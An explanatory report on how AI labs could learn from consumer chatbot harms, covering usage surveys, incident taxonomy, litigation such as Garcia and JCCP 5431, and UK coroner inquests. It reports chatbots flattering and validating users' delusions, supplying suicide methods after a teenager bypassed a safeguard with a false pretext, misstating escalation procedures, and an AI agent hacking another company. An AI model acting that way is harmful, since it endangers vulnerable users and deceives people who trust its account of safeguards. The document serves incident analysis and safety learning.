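# How frontier AI labs should learn from consumer chatbot harms

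## What counts as a chatbot incident, and what learning from one requires

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. A general chatbot is an all-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A companion chatbot is designed or marketed for an ongoing personal relationship with the user. Examples include Replika and Character.AI, the latter of which lets people talk to invented or borrowed characters. Since 2023, families, police and doctors have reported deaths, injuries and psychotic episodes after long exchanges with both kinds of chatbot. General chatbots come mostly from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and those labs have to decide what to do about such reports.

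### Who uses chatbots, and for what

General chatbots have far more users than character chatbots. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by the end of August 2026. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in mid-2025, most of them in their twenties or younger, and that its chief executive said users chatted for an average of 80 minutes a day.

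The two products are much less distinct in use than in marketing. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. It also found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Character.AI has too few users to account for most of the emotional use, so much of it probably happens on general chatbots. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with general chatbots, and that a third of those people consider the bot a friend. The gap between 10% and 27% is probably due largely to what each survey asked about, since Elon's description includes confiding, role-play and advice on important life issues.

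Children use these products too, including children below the official minimum age of 13. The nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Nearly half of teenagers used one at least weekly. NPR reported in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that most children who use chatbots turn to them for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

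Estimates of how many young people have an AI "companion" vary widely between surveys. An earlier Common Sense Media survey, summarised in Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried one. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a figure of 33% from a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Differences in country and age explain some of the gap, but different ideas of what counts as a companion probably explain more.

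### The harms people report

The reported harms fall roughly into five kinds, though many cases belong to more than one.

The first kind of incident is suicide or self-harm. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Other users have lost touch with reality. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes people whose delusions grew as ChatGPT encouraged their grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Clinicians have begun to see such patients. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases researchers classed as "AI psychosis" at one large medical center were people in their first psychotic episode.

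Violence towards others is rarer in the record but has prompted governments to get involved. Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* reports that a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left eight people dead in February 2026, months after OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over posts featuring gun violence. Dangerous medical or drug advice is a fourth kind of incident. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medication that was keeping her alive. The fifth is sexual or manipulative contact with minors. Character.AI bots reportedly held, and often started, sexually explicit conversations with a 13-year-old Colorado girl who later died by suicide. That last case also comes from Wikipedia, whose list is useful for finding cases but weak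 as proof of them, because it compiles press coverage and sometimes gives a plaintiff's claim as fact.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently, sorting 18 reported cases into addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. This scheme includes eating disorders and compulsive use but has no category for sexual contact with children. The collection has three cases of each kind, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

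### Incidents, near misses and sycophancy

An incident is an event in which the use of an AI system reportedly contributed to harm to a person. A parent's allegation in a court filing is enough to make a death an incident, without establishing whether the chatbot made any difference. The bar is deliberately low because most of the proof is in records that someone has to collect, so a lab that waited for proof before opening a file would open very few.

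A near miss is the same kind of failure as an incident, but it doesn't end in harm. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to act, but a friend happens to phone and the user doesn't go through with it. The chatbot has failed as badly as if nobody had called, and engineers can learn as much from the failure, but no coroner or journalist will hear of it. Near misses are presumably far more common than incidents, and usually only the company that holds the conversation logs can find them.

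Public databases tend to mix individual cases with other kinds of reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found twelve matching entries for 2025. Six concerned an individual who had died, self-harmed or thought about suicide, three reported safety tests in which nobody was in danger, and three were composite accounts covering many users. It would therefore be wrong to cite the search as finding "twelve incidents".

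Many of these cases involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. For most users, the result is something like excessive praise for a business plan. But someone who is becoming convinced that their family is poisoning them also gets agreement, possibly every day for weeks.

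### The layers of a chatbot product

People say that "the chatbot" failed, but a product like ChatGPT has several layers, which can fail separately.

Training gives a chatbot's underlying model its general tendencies, including sycophancy, which last until the company trains the model further or replaces it. The company then adds instructions and memory. The instructions are text, usually hidden from the user, that sets the tone and the prohibitions and, on a companion app, also creates the character. Memory is information stored from earlier chats. Each time the user writes, the software gives the model the instructions, the memory and the current conversation, so after thousands of messages the conversation itself can make the model behave very differently from how it did at the start.

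Classifiers are automated systems, separate from the chatbot, that score messages for signs of a risk such as self-harm or planned violence. Depending on how the company has set it up, a high score might display a crisis line, block a reply, alert a parent or send the conversation to an employee. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions safety notifications to parents and a planned feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Human reviewers examine what the classifiers flag. Managers above them decide how high a score must be before anyone reviews the conversation, what reviewers may do about it, and whether to release a new model.

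The right fix depends on which layer failed. In the Tumbler Ridge case, according to Wikipedia's summary of press reports, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leadership decided that the account's activity did not amount to a credible or imminent plan. If that is right, the company had noticed the danger signs, and a review should examine the threshold its leaders applied, which retraining the model would not have changed.

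Incidents can also come from a mismatch between layers. According to the same list, ChatGPT told a 26-year-old man that only imminent plans with specifics would go to the authorities. He then described such plans, nothing happened, and he died by suicide. His case is now the subject of a wrongful death lawsuit. If the account holds up, the model described an escalation procedure that did not work that way or perhaps did not exist. A team that tested only the model's tone or only the classifier's accuracy could easily have missed the mismatch.

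For the gravest dangers, managers at a frontier lab have a frontier safety framework to guide them, so they do not have to decide case by case. The framework is the lab's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and for how the lab must respond to the results. The labs wrote these frameworks with catastrophes in mind, and it is far from clear that the death of one user after a long conversation would trigger any action under them.

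### The learning cycle

A lab that learns from incidents does roughly the following:

1. It collects the evidence, from court filings and coroners' findings as well as from user complaints and its own logs.
2. It counts, so that one famous death does not pass for a pattern and a real pattern does not go unseen because nobody sued.
3. It judges how far the chatbot contributed, given everything else that was going on in the person's life.
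4. It finds the layer that failed.
5. It turns the failure into a test, fixes the product, and makes passing the test a condition of the next release.
6. It escalates live cases, so that a person sees the same warning signs in a current conversation while there is still time to act.
7. It carries the lesson into its rules for severe risks. A safeguard that wears away over a long conversation about suicide might wear away over a long conversation about weapons too.
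8. It reports what it found to governments and to other labs.
9. Someone, preferably from outside the lab, checks that all of this happened.

The steps are listed in this order for convenience, and escalation in particular cannot wait for the others. A lab also doesn't need to settle the third step before acting on the fourth, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user needs fixing whether or not it changed the outcome in the case that revealed the problem. A company in litigation has strong reasons to argue about whether its chatbot contributed to the harm, but letting that argument delay the engineering would be a bad mistake.

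Parts of the cycle are clearly feasible, because outsiders have done them using only public material. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had GPT-5 describe what the AI did in each of their 18 cases and what happened to the person. They used those descriptions to generate 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. They ran each scenario as a full conversation with four language models, with the simulated user getting steadily worse in line with clinical models of each condition. A smaller language model then graded the replies and rated about 37% of them as making further harm more likely.

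That percentage deserves little weight. No real users took part, the models are now old, and the grader saw each reply without the conversation before it, a method poorly suited to finding harm that builds up over a conversation. But one university group was able to go from a handful of press reports to thousands of test conversations, and a lab has the real transcripts to work from.

### What aviation and drug safety have that AI lacks

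In other industries, the law requires parts of this cycle. In the United States, an aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. The Board, which is independent of the aviation regulator, investigates, publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations. It leaves legal liability to the courts. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration any report of a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, whether or not they believe the drug was responsible. Mengesha and colleagues credit systematic monitoring with safety improvements in both fields. They write that AI lacks institutions for consistent reporting and agreed methods for interpreting reports, and that the few legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow and scattered.

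Drug safety is a closer parallel to chatbot harms than aviation is. A plane crash is obvious and leaves wreckage to investigate, but chatbot harms look more like side effects, spread thinly across a huge population in which some people were already in danger. Lonely or distressed people talk to chatbots, just as depressed people take antidepressants, so some would have come to harm anyway. Raw counts are misleading because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain using an idea from epidemiology, they combine how readily people report a harm, how many people use the product, and how often use leads to harm. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February 2026 to over a billion in August, so incidents could well have risen over those months even if the product had become slightly safer.

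Outsiders have less access to evidence about chatbots than about drugs. Hospitals can study a drug without the manufacturer's help, but a chatbot's maker holds most of the conversations and nearly all the records of what its classifiers and reviewers did. The maker can also change the product at any time.

### Does the cycle run?

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues argue that safety improvements come only after documented harm. They point out that Character.AI added suicide prevention features after a lawsuit, Replika changed its emotional bonding features after users became distressed, and OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after cases of psychosis emerged. There are other examples. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives, and the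 company then changed its guidelines on notifying the police.

The pattern is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Any organisation that learns from incidents will change things after them, so the timing alone is not grounds for criticism. The sample is also skewed, because lawsuits draw public attention to the changes that follow them, while a fix that began with an engineer reading flagged conversations may never become public. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it was building tests that simulate long mental health conversations, and that it would keep improving its technology independently of any litigation. It also asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out much of the story. That is a fair point, but OpenAI holds most of the missing information.

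In a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought complaints against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As lawsuits become more frequent, almost any safety change will come shortly after one, making it harder to tell whether a lab is learning from its own evidence or responding to its lawyers. A dated record of which case prompted each change, and when someone at the company first knew of that case, would help distinguish the two.

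## Getting evidence from lawsuits and state investigations

A lab that keeps a dated record of what it knew and what it changed has little reason to publish it. In the United States, a lawsuit is an outsider's strongest means of getting such records, because a court can order a company to hand them over. Labs can also learn from lawsuits, because a user's family can often describe what else was happening in the user's life and whether anyone had noticed a change. A company's logs contain only the user's conversations with the chatbot.

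### What each stage of a case yields

A lawsuit begins with the complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out their allegations. They are not allowed to knowingly make things up, but they choose what to include and do not have to mention times when the chatbot recommended a crisis line. The chat messages in a complaint are probably genuine, since the company holds the full log and could easily expose a forgery. Missing context is a greater risk, because a reply that looks appalling on its own may come from a story the user asked for, or may look even worse in the full conversation. The phrase "on information and belief" marks an allegation that the lawyers think is true but do not know first-hand.

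The company often responds first with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the case should fail even if every allegation is true. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The motion shows where OpenAI thinks its duties end, but it is poor evidence of what the company's classifiers detected. A judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the allegations are true, so a headline saying a case "can proceed" does not mean the court has found them to be true.

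If the case survives, the company files an answer admitting or denying the allegations. Admissions are valuable because a company has little reason to concede something false. Denials are less informative, since lawyers often deny nearly everything at this stage.

In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, including a lab's own records, and answer questions under oath. In a chatbot case, those records could include the full conversation, the model version that produced each reply, classifier scores, reviewers' notes, pre-release safety tests and messages about whether to delay the release. Documents that employees wrote before anyone expected a lawsuit are usually better evidence than anything the company's lawyers wrote afterwards. They still need careful reading, because one engineer's alarmed message doesn't establish what the company as a whole believed, and plaintiffs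 will pick the most damaging messages from a very large number.

Sworn testimony can explain the documents. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can press them on vague answers. But lawyers rehearse their witnesses, and "I don't recall" is hard to disprove. The most useful witness for a safety team is often the person the company must prepare to testify on its behalf, because that person can be required to say who set a threshold and on what evidence.

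Trial exhibits are the best material most outsiders will ever see, since both sides have had the chance to challenge them. A verdict is much less informative, because jurors answer a few legal questions and rarely give reasons. In KGM v. Meta, a social media case, a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, but an engineer could not tell from that figure which feature to change. The account of the award comes from *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, an announcement by the Lanier Law Firm, which was on the winning side.

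### Why much of it stays private

Lawyers exchange most discovery documents directly, without filing them in court, so there is no public copy to request. A protective order from the judge usually bars the recipients from sharing anything the other side has marked confidential. A party that files a document can ask the judge to seal it, which would keep it out of the public file.

Some of this secrecy protects users and their families. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the company filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal and limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. OpenAI added in December 2025 that the Raine family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. The family evidently wanted more of the record to be public than OpenAI had first disclosed, though the court had the final decision.

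Privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers for legal advice, and a related rule protects material it prepares for litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. A company may be able to withhold a post-incident review that its lawyers commissioned, but it can't withhold a classifier's log just by emailing it to a lawyer.

A confidential settlement can close off any evidence the lawsuit might still have made public. The plaintiff gets compensation and avoids a trial, the company avoids a verdict, and the documents usually stay under the protective order. Settling can be a reasonable choice for a grieving family, even though other labs and the public lose access to the evidence.

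### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, that their human-like design made him dependent on them, and that the company had released the app to minors without adequate safeguards. She also sued the company's two founders and Google.

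Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), it argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users have a constitutional right to receive, and that the chatbot was a service, to which product-liability law does not apply. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' speech rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

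The judge left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, but some press accounts made the ruling sound broader. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that she had rejected the argument for protection. The ruling also did not determine why Sewell died. It mattered for evidence because it let a plaintiff demand records about how a company had designed and tested a chatbot.

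In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle, and families in other states settled related cases at about the same time. The parties did not disclose the terms. Because no jury heard the case, the public never saw what those records might have shown about what testing Character Technologies did before it let teenagers use the app, whether any system or employee noticed the danger signs in Sewell's conversations, or what Google knew about the risks.

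Meanwhile, the company had announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at O'Melveny. A rival planning a similar character feature can't see the internal evidence behind that decision, so it can't tell whether a narrower fix had already failed.

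Kentucky's lawsuit may still reveal some of this, since a family's settlement does not bind a state. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot when it filed suit against Character Technologies. The same article describes an allegation that one child told the app more than 50 times that she intended to end her life, and that the company neither notified her parents nor tried to connect her with help. Checking the company's logs should quickly confirm or refute this.

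### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

The largest group of harm cases against a frontier lab is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in San Francisco. JCCP stands for Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, a California procedure that allows a judge to bring together lawsuits from different counties that raise common questions.

Plaintiffs' lawyers asked for coordination in November 2025, starting with eight cases. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls their motion "a partisan presentation" but a helpful guide. Five of the eight cases concerned deaths, including those of two minors. The other three plaintiffs survived and can testify about what they believed and did between messages. In a death case, that evidence has to come from the log and other people's memories.

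Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had put the number at thirteen after the hearing. The difference may come from a case that the judge declined to include because the plaintiffs had listed it on a spreadsheet without proper notice. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raine family and First County Bank, the plaintiff in a case over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, opposed it. The Raines had sued first, so they presumably had the most to lose from a delay.

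Judge Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime, he barred discovery motions, though the two sides still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

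Coordinating the cases should eventually make discovery much more useful. OpenAI can produce its common documents once for every plaintiff, and an engineer can testify once. An expert could also compare how the same safeguards worked across dozens of users, including which conversations the classifiers flagged, how far into each conversation the first warning came, and whether a person ever reviewed it. Nobody could make that comparison from a single family's case. In their motion, the plaintiffs said they expected terabytes of data and noted that the first eight cases involved the same version of ChatGPT, which would make the comparison cleaner. Under a protective order, however, the plaintiffs' experts might be the only outsiders able to make it.

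Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

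One of the newer cases concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. OpenAI had replaced its models several times in between, so discovery about one version will no longer cover every case. That makes the cases harder to compare, but comparing them could show whether a failure persisted from one model to the next.

The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI says, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, points out that defendants can win on these grounds and still face extensive discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. Decisions about discovery and sealing may therefore matter more than who wins to anyone trying to learn what went wrong.

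Internal documents most reliably become public at trial, but the coordinated cases have not reached trial, and Garcia ended before trial. Documents can also become public earlier, as attachments to motions, so anyone checking whether a lab's internal safety records have been released can search the court files for unsealed exhibits without waiting for a verdict.

### What the states have added

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it was dangerous. It bases its allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and the rest on information and belief. Much of its supporting material was already public. It cites OpenAI's website and social media posts for how the company marketed ChatGPT,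 and a *New Yorker* article for Altman's character.

Florida quotes diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about whether to keep the company a nonprofit. The entries came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Florida cites press accounts of them. They are internal documents, but they are evidence of the company's motives in 2017, not of how it tested a chatbot years later. Florida also alleges, without citing a source at that point, that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. If discovery confirmed that, it would show who was responsible for release decisions.

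Later that month, OpenAI received a subpoena from several states (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026) and said it would respond "constructively". An investigative subpoena compels a company to hand over information before anyone has sued. The public usually learns little from a subpoena while the investigation is open, but a state that later sues can often quote what it obtained. Internal safety documents could plausibly first become public that way.

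On 14 October, attorneys general in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share counsel and that large passages of the complaints are identical, so for most purposes the complaints count as one account rather than eight separate investigations. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. This charge could lead to useful discovery, because the states will want to compare what the company told parents with what its own staff had found.

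The states draw partly on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about a July incident in which one of its AI agents hacked into another company. An admission is strong evidence of what the company admits, but these admissions concern autonomous agents and are not evidence about conversations with suicidal users. A whistleblower's account is stronger evidence than a newspaper's summary of it, but weaker than the documents the whistleblower saw. Any internal document that appears in these complaints needs to be traced to its origin, since it could have come from a subpoena, from an employee or, like the diary entries, from another trial by way of the press.

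Allegations may also describe a version of a product that has since changed. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states replied that it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous, and Common Sense Media said some of the new protections didn't work as intended. A lab should test its current model for the problem described in an old allegation, since the allegation can be true of the earlier version without showing that a later fix failed.

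The terms of a state settlement can also be more public than those of a private one. In August 2026, Meta settled with nearly every state over social media addiction for $18 billion and agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders can check whether Meta carries out those measures, but they can't check compliance with Garcia's settlement because its terms are undisclosed.

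### Does litigation discourage learning?

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops a plaintiff from using a measure that a company took after an injury to prove negligence, a defect in the product or the need for a warning. In federal court, a family could not normally use parental controls introduced after their child's death to prove that the product had been defective without them. The rule addresses a common worry that lawsuits punish companies for improving their products, because any fix could be treated as an admission of fault.

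The protection has gaps, and chatbots fall into several of them:

- A plaintiff can use the later fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it.
- The rule covers only measures that came after the injury in question. With a product as widely used as ChatGPT, a fix that follows one person's death may precede another's, and the second family can cite it as evidence that the company knew of the danger.
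- Federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have held that an investigation or report after an accident is not itself a remedial measure. The fix may have protection that the post-incident review behind it lacks.
- California's own rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict product liability, under which a plaintiff need not prove that the company was careless.

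That last gap matters in JCCP 5431, where many plaintiffs are bringing strict-liability claims in a California court, so they may be able to show a jury the safeguards that OpenAI added later. If OpenAI persuades the court that ChatGPT is a service, it will probably also regain much of its protection against having those safeguards used as evidence.

The *Ault* court answered the original worry fairly well when it explained its holding. It thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unchanged, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of a single case. Recent events are consistent with this. OpenAI and Character Technologies both changed their products while families were suing them, and the O'Melveny lawyers report that some chatbot companies have begun to change their policies to prepare for state investigations.

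Lawyers often advise employees not to put speculation or criticism in writing, because a plaintiff may later show it to a jury. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's antitrust case over Google's search business, criticised the company for how far it had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had trained employees to be careful about what they wrote and had let many internal chats be deleted automatically. The case was not about chatbot safety, but Google is also a frontier lab, and habits like those would make an honest post-incident review very hard to write.

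Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the relevant records, and a court can punish it for destroying them. But no general rule requires it to write a candid review in the first place. In aviation, Congress bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from being used as evidence in damages suits, so investigators can write freely. Labs have no comparable protection for their own reviews.

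Litigation probably discourages companies from writing down what went wrong more than it discourages them from fixing it. That is still a serious problem, because a later team can easily undo an unexplained fix by accident, and other labs will find it hard to copy. A lab should probably record the facts as routine engineering work (which model replied, the classifier's score, who decided what and when) and keep legal advice in a separate document. Plaintiffs may obtain the factual record, but they can already obtain the logs, and a company that never investigated will have trouble persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

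### How OpenAI has conducted its cases

In November 2025, OpenAI published principles for handling these cases, promising to start with the facts, make its case respectfully and treat private information sensitively. It said its response to the Raines would include "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health and life because the complaint had presented selected parts of his chats. A defendant is entitled to say that, and the extra context may well matter to OpenAI's case.

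A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raine family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, and for photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". The request has a legal rationale, because friends and relatives may know about other causes of distress, and defendants in wrongful-death cases routinely look for such witnesses. But OpenAI could have asked for the names of people who had been close to Adam. Asking for the name of every mourner and for what was said at the memorial is hard to reconcile with a promise to handle these cases with care. In its December update, OpenAI said that its principles included "only seeking information that's relevant to the case", but it did not mention the memorial.

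The dispute matters beyond this case because labs need families to come forward. A parent may have the child's phone, know what happened in the final week and be able to identify the conversations that mattered. But a parent who expects a demand for the guest list may decide to tell the company nothing. A lab could reduce that fear by letting families report a death directly to its safety staff and promising in writing that its lawyers won't use the report against them in court.

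## Reading inquests and coroners' reports

In England and Wales, a coroner must investigate when someone dies violently, unnaturally or from an unknown cause, so a family can get a public account of the death without suing. Coroners are independent judicial officers who take evidence at a hearing called an inquest, which is usually public. An inquest may give a lab its first sworn account of what a user was doing in the days before they died. Much of that account comes from police officers, who have no financial stake in the outcome.

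### What an inquest decides

An inquest establishes who the person was and how, when and where they died. *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests* (Carter, 2026) describes this as the coroner's first task and preventing further deaths as the second. Neither task includes assigning blame, and the law forbids a coroner to word a conclusion so that it appears to decide anyone's criminal or civil liability.

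The formal conclusion can be a single word, such as "suicide", but a coroner may also record what contributed to the death. In *Leo Barber*, the assistant coroner Edmund Gritt (2025) found that a web forum about suicide had probably reinforced a 16-year-old user's decision to end his life, and so had contributed to his death. A coroner could make the same finding about a chatbot.

The evidence at an inquest often won't support a conclusion about cause. Particle's *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, describes an inquest into the death of a young woman whose last recorded phone activity was a set of messages asking ChatGPT for help. The pathologist could not determine why she died, and the inquest ended with an open conclusion. This doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to her death. But OpenAI can learn from the inquest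 that a user in trouble asked for help on a known date, and it may be able to look up what the chatbot answered.

### How a prevention of future deaths report works

A prevention of future deaths report is a coroner's formal notice to a person or organisation that could act to prevent further deaths. Under the official guidance, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*, a coroner must send a report when two conditions are met. Something in the investigation must raise a concern that circumstances creating a risk of other deaths exist or will arise, and the coroner must believe that someone should act to remove or reduce that risk.

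The first condition is fairly easy to meet. The second depends heavily on the individual coroner, and the courts have accepted that two coroners could reasonably reach opposite opinions on the same facts. Neither condition requires the danger to have caused the death under investigation. After the Grenfell Tower fire, for example, the coroner's report raised concerns about the survivors' mental health. A coroner could therefore write to a lab about a weak safeguard without deciding whether the safeguard would have saved anyone, a question that is hard to settle in lawsuits.

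The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner grants an extension. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it will do nothing. Coroners may not recommend a particular remedy, chase a missing reply, or ask for more detail when a reply is vague. At most, they can forward a poor reply to someone who might find it useful, such as a regulator.

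Under the same guidance, a coroner has no reason to send a report if the recipient has already dealt with the risk. That makes sense when a hospital has replaced a faulty alarm, but it could let many chatbot failures go unrecorded. Leo Barber's inquest ended almost 22 months after he died, and by then a frontier lab would have replaced its model several times. A lab can nearly always truthfully tell a coroner that it has replaced the model. But the coroner needs to know whether the new model fails in the same way, and can find out only by asking the lab.

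Publication is the main source of pressure. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* (2026) presumes that reports and replies will go online after her office removes private details and information that could help someone cause a death. She may decline to publish a reply that a company uses to dispute the coroner's decision to write to it.

### The inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker

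Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died by suicide in May 2025. The inquest took place in Winchester on 31 March 2026. A British Transport Police detective who had investigated the death told the inquest that Luca had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods the night before he died, according to the *Guardian*'s account, carried in SP Chronicle's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for ‘most successful’ way*. The chatbot had a built-in safeguard that pointed users to organisations such as Samaritans. Luca got past it by giving a false explanation for his questions, and ChatGPT supplied the information.

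The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read the conversation and noted that ChatGPT had shown some concern about why Luca was asking, "but it certainly doesn't stop the conversation". This suggests that the model detected the danger but continued anyway, so better detection alone might not have helped.

OpenAI responded that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations and guide people towards real-world support, and that it worked closely with mental health clinicians. The statement doesn't address the failure the detective described, so a reader can't tell whether the same false explanation would still work.

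Luca's parents had not known that he was struggling. The inquest also heard that a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school had been a formative factor, but the school was not called to give evidence. Wilkinson concluded that Luca had died by suicide, and the *Guardian* reported no finding on whether ChatGPT contributed. However, the OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, states that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death". Readers who relied on that entry would attribute to the inquest a finding that it was not reported to have made.

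Wilkinson said he was concerned about the impact of AI but, in the newspaper's paraphrase, felt unable to act because of its growing scope. The article doesn't mention a prevention of future deaths report. If he decided against one, he was entitled to, since the guidance lets coroners consider whether a report has any realistic prospect of being acted on. But the size of the AI industry doesn't obviously prevent a coroner from writing to one company about one safeguard, particularly when the coroner doesn't have to propose the remedy.

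### Has any coroner written to an AI company about a chatbot?

As of early December 2026, no published prevention of future deaths report is known to be addressed to OpenAI or to name a chatbot. One may still exist. Publication can lag by years: the batch in Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Prevention of Future Death Reports* for 12 November 2026 includes a report dated May 2023. Redaction could also hide a chatbot from a keyword search, because the Chief Coroner usually removes the names of websites that people used to plan a death, so it helps to search for the company as the recipient as well as for the product.

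So far, no lab appears to have been required to give a coroner a public, dated answer about a chatbot. There is no sign that anyone required a timetable from OpenAI in the Walker case, so outsiders can't hold it to one.

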